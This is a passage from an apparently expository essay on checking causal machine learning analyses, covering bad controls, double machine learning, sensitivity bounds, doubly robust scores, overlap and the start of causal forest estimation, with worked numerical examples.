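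Benchmarks are still useful. If a method has matched dozens of trials of similar programmes, with similar data, that record is probably better evidence than anything an analyst could learn by studying the method's trees. But she has to judge whether her own case is similar enough, and for that she needs to know why the method worked. For example, Chetty and colleagues' procedure did much worse with LaLonde's short list of covariates, so its record gives no reassurance to an analyst who lacks several years of earnings data. Most studies also have no trial to compare with, and the lack of one is usually the reason for doing them.

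Theorems can also make a method reliable, and an analyst can benefit from them without following the proofs. However, a theorem holds only under certain conditions, and an analyst who doesn't know them can't tell whether she is justified in relying on it. Reliability seems to reduce how much she has to understand, perhaps by a lot, but she still needs some understanding of the algorithm.

### Using only interpretable models

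In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) proposes avoiding the problem by not using black boxes for important decisions. She argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to the model, because if it were, people could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and readers don't know which cases it gets wrong.

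Rudin also rejects the idea that interpretable models have to be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained far more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. She also cites COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information, but according to Rudin, three rules do equally well: predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three prior offences.

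Rudin's evidence comes from prediction, where researchers can compare a simple model with a complicated one on held-out outcomes. Treatment effects have no such score, so it is much harder to show that a simple effect model is as accurate as a complicated one. And the jobseeker equation meets any reasonable standard of interpretability but still misleads people about the average effect.

Her point about finding errors still applies to causal work. Analysts are more likely to notice that a variable makes no sense if they can see what it does. A study with a few covariates may need only a regression with the right interaction terms. Rehill and Biddle partly agree with her. They advise against using causal machine learning unless it adds something that standard methods can't, such as a way to look for differences in effect when there is little theory about who benefits. In their study of Australian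 degrees, however, they found that a single tree was a poor substitute for the full forest.

### What a decision-maker needs to know

This understanding matters to a minister too, even though she will probably see only one number in a briefing. Suppose a place on the jobseekers' course costs $1,500 and the gain in earnings lasts a single year. If the number is the regression coefficient, $1,529, she will conclude that the course just covers its cost. But the people who take it gain only $1,333 on average, so the existing programme loses money. Offering it to everybody else would be worthwhile, because they would gain $2,286 on average, and offering it only in the countryside would be better still.

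The minister needs an estimate of the effect on the people her decision concerns, and an analyst who knows that the coefficient is not such an estimate. She doesn't need the formula for the weights, so a summary may well be enough for her, provided that somebody else understands both the algorithm and the model. Rehill and Biddle propose a similar division of labour. But they also expect her to decide how far to trust the summary, and experiments suggest that people find this difficult.

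### Experiments on how people use algorithmic advice

Researchers have documented both automation bias, which means following an algorithm too readily, and algorithm aversion, which means ignoring it when it would have helped. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes the evidence on whether prediction tools improve decisions as mixed, and reports that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance. Rehill and Biddle worry that a causal forest could bias decisions more than a familiar regression would. This is reasonable because a causal forest is complex, but it is still a guess.

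Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people advice and varied whether they thought it came from an algorithm or a person. Participants estimated a quantity from an image in one experiment, and in two others they forecast the popularity of songs or how attractive one person would find another. Lay people followed the advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, but this preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and Logg and colleagues found that this made them less accurate than the lay people.

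In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019) tested whether people can tell how good an algorithm is. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The participants made predictions about pretrial release and loans with the help of a risk assessment, a tool that estimates how likely a bad outcome is. Green and Chen set three standards: people should predict better with the tool than without it, correctly judge its accuracy and their own, and treat different groups without bias. The participants consistently met only one of these standards. They could not judge accuracy effectively, no matter how Green and Chen presented the tool.

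*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an earlier experiment on how people departed from a tool's predictions about defendants. Participants were 36.4% more likely to raise the predicted risk when the defendant was black than when he was white, and 21.5% less likely to lower it. Rehill and Biddle cite Green and Chen's work as showing that people trusted an algorithm to make obviously biased decisions. But the bias in these figures came from the participants' own changes to the predictions, so the results are at least as much a warning about human oversight as about excessive trust.

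In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2022) found a similar problem in an online experiment. When participants had to delegate a decision completely, 66% preferred an algorithm's recommendation to an equally accurate one from a person. The share rose by 7 percentage points when they could adjust the recommendation, but the adjustments made the final decisions less accurate.

These results support Rehill and Biddle's claim that people often give algorithmic evidence the wrong weight, but they offer less support for the idea that transparency would fix this. Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting and structuring their risk assessment, and although some improved performance, people still couldn't judge its accuracy. But the participants were online workers with no training in the method, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether a trained analyst would benefit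 from understanding it. All of these experiments used predictions or recommendations, many of which researchers could check against a known answer. Rehill and Biddle call for similar experiments with causal analyses, where participants would have no such answers to learn from.

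## Checking the covariates and the causal assumptions

Before fitting any model, the analyst has to decide which variables to adjust for and what she must assume for the adjustment to work. Even complete transparency may not reveal a mistake at this stage, so she can understand the algorithm perfectly, read every coefficient in the fitted model and still report half of the true effect.

### A wrong answer from a transparent model

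Suppose a lottery decides who takes a training course. D is 1 for people who take it and 0 for everyone else, and Y is their later earnings, in thousands of dollars above some baseline:

Y = D + U

U is everything else that affects earnings, such as drive, and has a variance of 1. The course raises earnings by exactly $1,000. Six months after it ends, a caseworker rates everybody's job prospects. The rating reflects the course, the person's drive and some random error e, which is independent of U and also has a variance of 1:

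M = D + U + e

Comparing the mean earnings of the two groups gives the right answer, because of the lottery. But an analyst who wants to compare like with like might add the rating to the regression. M − D equals U + e, and half the variance of that sum comes from U, so the best linear guess at U is half of M − D. Least squares therefore settles on

predicted Y = D + 0.5(M − D) = 0.5D + 0.5M

and the course appears to add only $500. To see why, take two people with the same rating, only one of whom took the course. The course gave the trained person an extra point, so the other must have made up that point through drive or luck, and on average half of it was drive. The regression is comparing trained people with more driven untrained people.

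Inspecting the algorithm or the model would not reveal this. The least squares solution is unique, and the equation has two coefficients that anyone can read. Testing the equation on held-out data would be misleading, since adding M halves the unexplained variance. More data only brings the coefficient closer to 0.5. If the course had raised the rating by three points, the coefficient would have been −0.5.

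The data can't show whether the equation is correct either. If U and e are normally distributed, the same data could come from a world where caseworkers give the rating before the course, the rating influences who enrols, and the course really adds $500. The equation would be correct in that world. To tell the two worlds apart, the analyst has to know when the caseworkers gave the rating and how people got onto the course.

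Econometricians call a variable like M a bad control. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) include this case among 18 small causal graphs and suggest that it explains a puzzle in epidemiology. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight the pattern reverses. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, so an underweight baby whose mother doesn't smoke probably has some other problem, such as a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking.

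### Checking each variable before fitting

An analyst can guard against such mistakes with a procedure that needs no model, and a reviewer can repeat it from the list of variables.

1. State the effect sought, including for whom and over what period. If the course works partly by getting people into better occupations, that gain is part of its total effect, and adjusting for later occupation would remove it.
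2. Draw the assumed causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, and include causes that nobody measured. Then find every path that links treatment and outcome other than through the treatment's own effects. Adjusting for a common cause, such as past earnings, closes a path. Adjusting for a common effect, such as the caseworker's rating, opens one.
3. Date each variable relative to the treatment. What matters is the date of the fact, not of the record, so a survey after the course can still supply a date of birth.
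4. Drop the variables that the treatment could have changed, or replace them with earlier values.
5. Record how missing values are filled. Suppose past earnings are blank for people whom no employer reported to the tax office. Filling the blanks with the average would make people with the worst records look ordinary. Filling them in from later earnings would be worse, because part of the course's effect would leak into a variable that is supposed to predate it.

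For the training course, the third and fourth steps might look like this:

| Variable | Could the course have changed it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in the two years before enrolment | No | Keep |
| Date of birth, from a survey after the course | No | Keep |
| Caseworker's rating six months after the course | Yes | Drop |
| Occupation a year after the course | Yes | Use occupation at enrolment |
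| Current neighbourhood | Yes, since people move for work | Use address at enrolment |

Checking the covariates can rule out most of them. The Australian study of degrees and earnings kept only 33 of almost 7,000 possible controls, mostly because the survey measured the others years after people had left education.

Software can pick a suitable set of controls from a causal graph, but somebody who knows the subject has to supply the graph. An analyst can't choose controls by date alone, because a variable can predate the treatment and still be a bad control. Suppose the treatment is a training course, and people go to a careers fair beforehand either because they live near the job centre, which also makes it easier to enrol, or because they are ambitious, which also raises their earnings. Distance and ambition may be unrelated in the whole population, but among people at the fair, those who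 live far from the job centre are mostly the ambitious ones. An analyst who adjusts for attendance will therefore compare trained people with more ambitious untrained people. If the fair also helps people find work, the estimate is biased whether she adjusts for attendance or not.

Dropping a variable can also bias an estimate. In *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026) studied how losing a job affects earnings by comparing how earnings changed for workers who lost their jobs and for those who didn't. Job loss pushes people into lower-ranked occupations, so current occupation is a bad control. But earnings also grow at different rates in different occupations, so the analyst can't ignore occupation. Caetano and colleagues propose controlling for occupation before the job loss or, under further assumptions, estimating what the worker's occupation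 would have been without it. Their estimates of the earnings loss were roughly 30% smaller than those they got by including current occupation or by leaving occupation out. They warn that in some applications none of these assumptions will be plausible, so the effect can't be identified.

### Why automatic selection does not solve the problem

Double machine learning can handle more covariates than there are people in the data, which can lead analysts to include everything available and let the algorithm choose. One common version, double selection, runs the lasso twice, once to find covariates that predict the outcome and once to find those that predict the treatment. It then regresses the outcome on the treatment and every covariate that either run picked. The second run is meant to catch confounders only weakly related to the outcome, which an ordinary lasso would miss.

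The method is also likely to select bad controls. For example, the caseworker's rating predicts both earnings and who took the course, so with enough data both runs would select it.

*Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* (Hünermund, Louw and Caspi, 2021) uses simulations to measure how much bad controls bias estimates. Each simulation had 1,000 people, 100 covariates and a true effect of 1, and only ten of the covariates mattered. When those ten were genuine confounders, double selection had an average bias of 0.000. When they were bad controls (pre-treatment variables such as attendance at a careers fair), its estimate was too low by 0.120. A lasso on the outcome alone did no worse, with an estimate too low by 0.119. Double selection typically picked all ten bad controls, while the lasso picked five.

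The bias was much larger when the treatment changed the ten covariates, the covariates changed the outcome, and something unmeasured affected both. In this case, the true direct effect, the part that does not run through those covariates, was 1, and the estimate was 0.534 too low. A single bad control among the 100 lowered the estimate by 0.134, or by 0.054 if it was of the careers-fair kind.

Hünermund and colleagues also re-estimated the gap between men's and women's wages in six waves of an American survey. The economists who assembled the data had deliberately left out marital status, because it probably both affects and reflects women's decisions about work. When Hünermund and colleagues added it to the candidate variables, double selection selected it in every wave, and the estimated gap was on average 10.6% larger than in the benchmark regression. In 2011 the estimate from double selection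 rose from about 12.7% to 15.0%. This is weaker evidence than the simulations, because nobody knows the true gap, the changes are not much bigger than the standard errors, and in 1981 adding marital status made almost no difference to double selection. The results do show that double selection will select a doubtful variable if researchers include it among the candidates.

Better selection algorithms still depend on a suitable list of candidate covariates. Kwon and Steiner (2026), in *Covariate Selection for Doubly Robust Double/debiased Machine Learning Estimators for Causal Inference*, point out that the lasso may choose different covariates for the outcome and propensity models, and may leave needed ones out of both. They propose refitting both models with every covariate that either lasso chose, which consistently removed more confounding bias in their simulations. But they assume that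 the full list of candidates is enough to remove confounding. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) notes that researchers can't test directly whether a list contains bad controls or lacks important confounders, so they have to justify their choice of covariates using theory and knowledge of the subject.

Hünermund and colleagues conclude that a small model with only the most relevant covariates may be preferable, since each variable needs its own justification. But a short list can do much worse than a long one, as Chetty and colleagues found when they compared LaLonde's list with their own. Their list relied heavily on earnings and employment before the course, which an analyst can justify as a group. A long list seems defensible when she can justify its variables this way, but much less so when it simply includes everything in the database.

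### Confounders that nobody measured

Even if every variable on the list belongs there, the list may omit an important one, such as motivation. Rehill (2024), in *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?*, reviewed 133 applied papers and found that 72 relied on adjusting for observed covariates. Only 18 reported a test that might have cast doubt on unconfoundedness, always a placebo treatment or a dummy outcome. Rehill suggests that researchers could also bound the error from unobserved confounders.

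Sensitivity analysis does this by asking how strong a missing confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, worked out a version for causal machine learning. It is simplest in the partially linear model, with its single constant effect. The analyst first estimates the effect as usual, without the missing confounder. The error from leaving it out is then at most

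|ρ| × √R²_Y × √(R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) × S

The analyst has to supply three of these quantities:

- R²_Y is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that the confounder could explain, after the treatment and the recorded covariates have explained what they can.
- R²_D is the share of the remaining variation in the treatment that it could explain, after the recorded covariates.
- ρ is a correlation that measures how far the errors it causes in the two models line up. A confounder can be strongly related to both treatment and outcome and still cause no bias if these errors cancel out across people. The cautious choice is 1.

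The last quantity, S, is estimated from the data as the square root of the ratio of the outcome's unexplained variance to the treatment's unexplained variance. Covariates that predict the outcome well make S smaller, which leaves less room for bias, while covariates that predict the treatment well make it larger, because they leave less variation in treatment to learn from. The formula comes from theory about the algorithm and S comes from the fitted nuisance models, but the strength of the missing confounder has to come from another source.

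Chernozhukov and colleagues applied this to 401(k) plans, American retirement accounts available only through an employer. In a 1991 survey, eligible workers had $19,559 more in net financial assets than ineligible workers. Adjusting for age, income, education and five other characteristics, using double machine learning with random forests, reduced the difference to $9,002, with a standard error of $1,394.

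The survey did not record what kind of firm people worked for. Firms that offer a plan often add their own money to it, up to about 5% of salary, and Chernozhukov and colleagues used this to decide how strong the missing confounder could be. They reasoned that three years of the largest such contributions would explain about 4% of the remaining variation in assets. For eligibility they assumed 3%. They set ρ to 1, and the published figures imply an S of about $121,000, so the largest possible error is roughly

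1 × √0.04 × √0.03 × $121,000 ≈ $4,200

The effect would then lie between about $4,800 and $13,200. Allowing for sampling error as well lowers the bottom of the range to $2,497, which is still above zero.

They also report a robustness value of 5.4%. A confounder that explains less than 5.4% of the remaining variation in both eligibility and assets could not bring the lower confidence limit down to zero. In a more flexible model that lets the effect vary, the estimate was $7,949 and the robustness value 4.5%. (For that model the formula measures the confounder's link to treatment by how much more precisely it would let the analyst predict eligibility.)

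Whether 5.4% is reassuring depends on what the missing confounder might be. The figure describes a confounder's strength, not a probability, and nothing in the data shows that the real confounder is weaker than this. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore compared it with covariates in the data. A confounder as strong as income could overturn the result, but one a quarter as strong could not. They argue that no characteristic of a firm is likely to matter as much as income does when people choose a job. That argument is reasonable, but the survey can't show whether it is true.

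The conclusion is also firmer for the average effect than for particular groups. When Chernozhukov and colleagues split workers into four income groups, the range for the second-lowest group included values slightly below zero. Rehill doubts that anyone yet knows how to extend such bounds to the thousands of separate estimates a causal forest produces.

The method also does not protect against bad controls, because the formula relies on the assumption that adjusting for the recorded covariates and the missing confounder together would give the right answer. One of the eight covariates in the 401(k) study is whether the worker pays into an individual retirement account, which people open for themselves. A worker who gains access to a 401(k) might well stop paying into one. If so, the treatment changes a covariate, and a high robustness value would not reveal the problem.

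## Checking the adjustment for confounding

An analyst who has chosen the right covariates can still adjust for them badly. A machine learning model that predicts earnings from age, schooling and work history captures only part of their influence, and the rest can look like an effect of the training course. Double machine learning reduces this error. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) sets out the method and proves when it works. A reviewer can check much of the adjustment with a few numbers.

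### Regressing residuals on residuals

The method is simplest in the partially linear model:

Y = θD + g(X) + u

D = m(X) + v

Here θ is the effect, g and m can be functions of any shape, and u and v are the parts of the outcome and the treatment that the covariates can't predict. D can be 1 or 0, or a quantity such as weeks of training. The procedure, as *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* describes it, goes roughly like this:

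1. Split the people at random into equal groups, called folds.
2. Set one fold aside. On all the others, train one model to predict the outcome from the covariates and another to predict the treatment.
3. Use both models to make predictions for the people in the fold set aside, and subtract these from the actual values. The differences are called residuals.
4. Repeat this for each fold, so that everybody has residuals from models trained on other people.
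5. Regress the outcome residuals on the treatment residuals. The slope is the estimated effect.

The last step checks whether people who had more training than their covariates predict also earned more than their covariates predict. Ahrens and colleagues note that if both models are ordinary linear regressions fitted to the full sample, the slope equals the treatment coefficient from a regression of the outcome on the treatment and covariates. Double machine learning extends this old result to forests, neural networks and other flexible learners.

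The number of folds is a matter of judgement. Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five worked better than two in a variety of examples. Published applications most often use ten, probably because that is the default in the statistics program Stata.

### How regularisation biases the naive method

A more obvious approach is to use machine learning only for the outcome. The analyst estimates g(X), subtracts it from Y, and regresses the remainder on D. To see what goes wrong, suppose there is one covariate and the true effect is 1:

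D = X + v

Y = D + X + u

X, v and u are independent of each other, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Regularisation might shrink the estimated contribution of X to the outcome to 0.8X. Subtracting this from Y leaves D + 0.2X + u. Since X also raises D, the regression attributes part of the leftover 0.2X to the treatment. The covariance of X and D is 1 and the variance of D is 2, so the estimate is

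1 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 1.10

With 10,000 people the standard error would be about 0.007, so the analyst would report a precise estimate that was wrong by about 14 standard errors. A larger sample usually reduces the shrinkage, but the sampling error tends to fall faster, so the bias can grow relative to the margin of error.

Now take the same data and use residuals. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Y = 2X + v + u, so the correct slopes on X are 2 for the outcome and 1 for the treatment. If regularisation shrinks both by a tenth, to 1.8 and 0.9, the outcome residual is 0.2X + v + u and the treatment residual is 0.1X + v. Regressing one on the other gives

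(0.2 × 0.1 + 1) / (0.1² + 1) = 1.02/1.01 ≈ 1.01

The error has fallen from 0.10 to 0.01, although both nuisance models are wrong. If the outcome slope is too low by a and the treatment slope by b, the bias is

b(a − b) / (1 + b²)

Each term in the numerator multiplies two errors together, so halving both errors cuts the bias to about a quarter, whereas halving the error in the naive method only halves the bias. Statisticians call this insensitivity to small nuisance errors Neyman orthogonality, after Jerzy Neyman, who introduced the idea in 1959.

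The protection is only against small errors. If the treatment slope is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the estimate becomes

(0.2 × 0.5 + 1) / (0.5² + 1) = 1.10/1.25 = 0.88

which is further from the truth than the naive 1.10. A perfect outcome model would make this worse, giving 1/1.25 = 0.80. A perfect treatment model, on the other hand, gives exactly 1 however bad the outcome model is. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* describes the residual method as safe if the error in either model goes to zero, but the arithmetic supports this only for the treatment model.

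Chernozhukov and colleagues also give a version in which the bias depends only on the product of the two errors. Like the naive method, it subtracts the estimate of g(X) from Y, but it then uses the treatment residual to isolate the variation in D that X doesn't explain. With 0.8X as the estimate of g(X) and a treatment slope of 0.5, it estimates the effect as 1.6/1.5, or about 1.07. This version requires an estimate of g(X) itself, which is harder to get than a prediction of Y because D also contributes to Y.

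### What the theorem guarantees

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the error of the final estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of people, and that the estimate is approximately normally distributed around the true effect. The analyst can then calculate the standard error as if she knew the nuisance functions exactly. The main condition for the residual method is that

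(treatment error) × (treatment error + outcome error)

shrinks faster than 1/√N. Each error is the typical distance between a model's prediction and the true average for people with the same covariates. It's enough for both to shrink faster than N^(−1/4), the slow rate at which halving an error takes sixteen times as many people.

With 10,000 people, 1/√N is 0.01 and N^(−1/4) is 0.1. The slopes of 1.8 and 0.9 have errors of 0.2 and 0.1, which lead to a bias of about 0.01, the same size as the standard error of the estimate. Nuisance models this accurate are not quite good enough, though an analyst could reasonably be pleased with them, because a 95% confidence interval would contain the true effect only about 83% of the time.

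For the lasso, the condition depends on how many covariates matter. Suppose 5 covariates affect the treatment and 150 affect the outcome. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, the product of these numbers, 750, should be far below N, which is plausible with 10,000 people. Without sample splitting, the sum of their squares, 22,525, would have to be far below N, and it clearly isn't.

Cross-fitting deals with overfitting by predicting each person's outcome with a model trained on other people. A flexible model trained on a person's own outcome partly reproduces it, including the part that the treatment caused. Suppose the outcome model has the correct slope of 2 but moves each prediction a tenth of the way towards that person's actual outcome. The outcome residual falls from v + u to 0.9(v + u), and regressing it on the correct treatment residual gives 0.90 instead of 1. The model might still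 predict well for new people, so its accuracy on held-out data would not reveal the problem.

Ahrens and colleagues measured the effect of cross-fitting in 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 observations each. The true effect was zero, and the analysis used instruments, variables that affect the outcome only by changing the treatment. Boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, gave an average estimate of 0.37 without cross-fitting, and none of the 95% confidence intervals contained zero. With cross-fitting, the average was −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained zero. Both versions had the orthogonality property, so orthogonality alone did not prevent the bias.

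Cross-fitting is also easy to get wrong in code. *crossfit* (2026), a paper about a cross-fitting software package, warns of data leakage and of accidentally reusing training data. For example, if a dataset has several yearly records for each worker and the program splits it by record, the model will train on some of a worker's records and make predictions for the others. Ahrens and colleagues advise keeping all of one person's records in the same fold. A reviewer can check the folds with a few lines of code, but would be unlikely to discover a bad split from the fitted models.

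The theorem's other conditions vary in how far an analyst can check them:

| Condition | How far the analyst can check it |
|---|---|
| The covariates remove all confounding | Not from the data, as with motivation |
| The effect is the same for everybody (partially linear model only) | Partly, by fitting a model that lets it vary |
| The covariates do not fully determine the treatment | Partly, from the estimated propensity scores or the spread of the treatment residuals |
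| The nuisance errors shrink fast enough | Only indirectly, by comparing learners on held-out people |
| Each prediction comes from models trained on other people | Yes, in the code |
| People's data are independent of each other | Mostly from knowing how somebody collected them |

The rate condition is hard to check because it describes how errors shrink as samples grow, and the analyst has only one sample. She also can't observe the size of the error directly, because a held-out score combines the model's mistakes with variation that no model could predict. In the example, the average squared treatment residual is 1.01 with a slope of 0.9 and 1.00 with the correct slope. With 10,000 people, this figure varies by about 0.014 by chance, so on its own it can't show that the slope is wrong. Comparing two models on the same people is much more sensitive, but it requires a better model to compare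 with.

### Whether this is algorithmic transparency

The final step of double machine learning is algorithmically transparent in Lipton's stricter sense. It is a least squares regression on one variable, so it has a unique solution unless the treatment residuals are all zero. The earlier steps may not be transparent in this sense. If the nuisance learner is a neural network, a second training run may lead to a different estimate.

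The theorem describes how the estimate behaves if the nuisance models are accurate enough, however training made them accurate. An analyst can therefore have a proof about the estimator without understanding the learner inside it.

But the proof holds only if its condition is met, and views on whether methods meet it have become more cautious. In 2016, Chernozhukov and colleagues wrote that suitable rates were available for most commonly used methods, though they had to be worked out case by case. They also tried deep learning in their applications but left out the results because of problems with stability and computation. Ahrens and colleagues, who include two of the same economists, now warn that many of the guarantees do not cover off-the-shelf software with default settings. Some analyses of tree-based methods find cases where the predictions for particular covariate values do not converge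 to the truth. No known method reaches the N^(−1/4) rate for a complicated function of many variables unless the function has some simplifying structure.

The later view seems safer for applied work. In the strict sense, double machine learning is transparent in how it combines the nuisance models, but the whole procedure is only as transparent as its least understood learner. In the broader sense, it is transparent because it provides an account of how mistakes in one step affect the next, which is what an analyst most needs to know about an algorithm.

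The analyst needs much less from the learner in a randomised trial, because she already knows the propensity score. The outcome model only has to improve as the data grow, however slowly. Chernozhukov and colleagues reanalysed a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a cash bonus for finding a job quickly. They used five machine learning methods and two combinations of them, and every estimate of the effect on the logarithm of unemployment duration was between −0.073 and −0.085. The spread is about a third of a standard error, so the choice of learner made little difference.

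### The doubly robust score and a misprint

When effects vary, the partially linear model has the same weighting problem as the jobseeker regression. An analyst who wants the ATE of a yes-or-no treatment can use the doubly robust score instead. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2017), in *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects*, build their estimate on it. For each person the score is

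Γ = g(1,X) − g(0,X) + D(Y − g(1,X))/e(X) − (1 − D)(Y − g(0,X))/(1 − e(X))

and the estimated ATE is its average over everyone. Here g(1,X) and g(0,X) are the predicted outcomes with and without the treatment, and e(X) is the propensity score. The first two terms are the predicted effect. The other two correct it, using the errors in predicting the outcomes that actually happened. Dividing by the propensity score makes a treated person who had a one-in-five chance of treatment count for five people.

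The score is called doubly robust because its average is right if either the outcome predictions or the propensity scores are right. Suppose everybody has a propensity of 0.5, and the mean outcome is 3 with the treatment and 1 without it, so the effect is 2. If the analyst predicts 2.5 instead of 3 for the outcome with treatment, the predicted effect is 1.5. The outcomes of treated people, who are half the sample, are on average 0.5 higher than predicted, so the correction adds 0.5 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.5 and the estimate is 2, as it should be. If she also uses a propensity of 0.8 for everybody, the correction is only 0.5 × 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.31, and the estimate is 1.81.

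Rehill and Biddle give a different formula in the published version of their paper. In the same notation, writing e, g₁ and g₀ for the propensity and the two predictions, it is

Γ = DY/e − (1 − D)Y/(1 − e) + (g₁ − g₀) − (D − e)/(e(1 − e)) × (g₁ − g₀)

The previous example shows that this can't be right, even with perfect nuisance models. The first two terms average 3 − 1 = 2, g₁ − g₀ adds another 2, and the last part averages zero because D − e does. The total is 4, while the true effect is 2.

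The formula counts the effect twice, once in the weighted outcomes and again in the predictions. A correct version that begins with the same two terms is

Γ = DY/e − (1 − D)Y/(1 − e) − (D − e) × (g₁/e + g₀/(1 − e))

which averages 2 in the example. The mistake may well exist only in print, since Rehill and Biddle describe the method as implemented in grf, a standard software package with its own code for the calculation. But an analyst who programmed the printed formula would double every average effect.

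Rehill and Biddle want analysts to be able to do this kind of checking, which takes a minute with invented numbers. The test has to use a known effect that isn't zero, because doubling a placebo treatment's true effect of zero would not expose the mistake. Ideally, it should also use a propensity other than 0.5, because some mistakes disappear when the two groups are equally large. Inspecting the fitted models would not help, because they could all be perfect despite the mistake.

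### Overlap and extreme propensity scores

Dividing by the propensity score is risky when the score is close to zero. A treated person with a propensity of 0.01 counts as 100 people. In a study of 1,000 people, if she earns $5,000 more than predicted, she alone adds $500 to the estimated ATE. The same problem is harder to see with the residual method, because people whose treatment the covariates predict almost perfectly barely affect the slope.

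Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, recommends checking overlap before choosing an estimator. He proposes reporting the distribution of estimated propensity scores in each group, the share of people whose scores fall outside limits chosen in advance, and the rule for handling those people. His main example is how quitting smoking affects weight, among 1,566 Americans of whom 403 quit. Their estimated scores ran from 0.044 to 0.759, inside his limits of 0.025 and 0.975, so the rule changed nobody's score. Six doubly robust estimates of the weight gain ranged only from 3.32 to 3.39 kilograms. When he used the supported-work trainees and men from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, where overlap is poor, the estimators diverged sharply.

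Analysts either drop people with extreme scores or cap the scores, and "trimming" can mean either. Dropping people, as Imbens and Xu did, changes the population that the estimate describes. Capping the scores at a floor of 0.025 limits any treated person's weight to 40, so the woman with the surprising earnings would add $200 instead of $500. Capping keeps everybody in the study, but the estimate then relies more heavily on the outcome model for people who have few counterparts. Cutoffs vary between studies. Chernozhukov and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.99 for the 401(k) data, which would allow weights of up to 100.

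A plot of propensity scores can make overlap look better or worse than it is. Suppose 60% of welders and no clerks take the course, and the two occupations are equally large. A treatment model that ignores occupation gives everybody a score of 0.3, so the plot shows perfect overlap even though no clerk was trained. An overfitted model can give extreme scores to people whose real chances of taking the course were moderate. Karim therefore calls a good plot reassuring but not conclusive, and suggests also checking the largest weights and whether weighting makes the covariates of the treated and untreated groups similar.

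### Testing the nuisance models

The plot depends on the quality of the model behind it, so the analyst also has to test how well each nuisance model predicts. This takes little extra computation, because cross-fitting has already produced predictions for people outside each model's training data. The usual measure is the out-of-sample R², the share of the variation in held-out values that a model predicts.

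R² needs to be interpreted with care because the highest achievable value is usually unknown. In the earlier example, X explains half the variation in the treatment, so no model can achieve an R² above 0.5 in a large sample. The slope of 0.9 gives 0.495 and the slope of 0.5 gives 0.375. An analyst who saw only the second value might conclude that the treatment was hard to predict. She would notice the problem if a second learner achieved an R² close to 0.5, or if she plotted the treatment residuals against X. The correlation between the residuals and X is 0.45 with the slope of 0.5, which means that much of the confounding remains, compared with 0.10 with the slope of 0.9.

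If the treatment model's R² is close to 1, too little variation in treatment is left to estimate its effect well, or the model includes a bad control, such as the caseworker's rating. Propensity scores also need a calibration check, because the weights use their actual values. Among held-out people with scores around 0.2, about a fifth should turn out to have taken the course.

Comparing learners is the most useful of these checks, and many researchers leave it out. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* reviewed 36 published applications, 27 of which used a single learner. The lasso and random forests were the most common choices. In the review's own simulations, the lasso gave biased estimates when confounding was nonlinear and the covariates didn't include transformed variables, such as squares. The review recommends choosing learners by how well they predict the treatment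 and the outcome, with boosted trees as a default.

A small change to the example shows how badly this can go. Let X have a standard normal distribution, and suppose that both very low and very high values of X raise the treatment and the outcome:

D = X² + v

Y = D + X² + u

The best straight line through either relationship is flat, so a lasso that uses only X will predict the average for everybody. The residuals still contain all the confounding, and the estimate is about 1.67 when the true effect is 1. Both models have an out-of-sample R² of about zero, which the analyst could easily take as a sign that the treatment was nearly random. A random forest trained on enough data would approach an R² of 0.67 for the treatment and 0.8 for the outcome, and comparing these with the lasso's scores would show that the lasso had failed.

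Accuracy matters more than readability in a nuisance model. The lasso's treatment model is a single number and very easy to read, while the forest that would fix the estimate might contain a thousand trees, too many for anyone to follow. Unlike effect models, nuisance models predict something that is in the data, so an analyst can measure their accuracy and tell that a forest predicts enrolment better than an equation does without understanding either.

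Inspecting the forest can still help to find mistakes. If it relies mostly on the caseworker's rating, a ranking of its most important covariates will show this, whereas the R² will only be higher. The analyst should have caught this mistake when she checked when each variable was recorded, but the ranking gives her a second chance. The ranking can't show whether the forest has removed the confounding, so she needs the held-out predictions and the residuals to check that.

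## Checking how a causal forest estimates varying effects

An analyst can't check an effect model against held-out data, so she has to rely on knowing how the algorithm produces its estimates, on theorems about it, and on indirect tests. Wager and Athey introduced the causal forest, and *Generalized Random Forests* (Athey, Tibshirani and Wager, 2016) develops the version in the grf software package.

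### From residuals to forest weights

For a yes-or-no treatment, grf works roughly like this:

1. Predict everybody's treatment and outcome from the covariates and keep the residuals, as in double machine learning.
2. Draw a random subsample of people, by default half of them, and divide it at random into two equal parts.
3. Grow a tree on the first part, splitting people where the estimated effects differ most.
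4. Send the second part down the finished tree, so that each person lands in a leaf, one of the tree's final groups.
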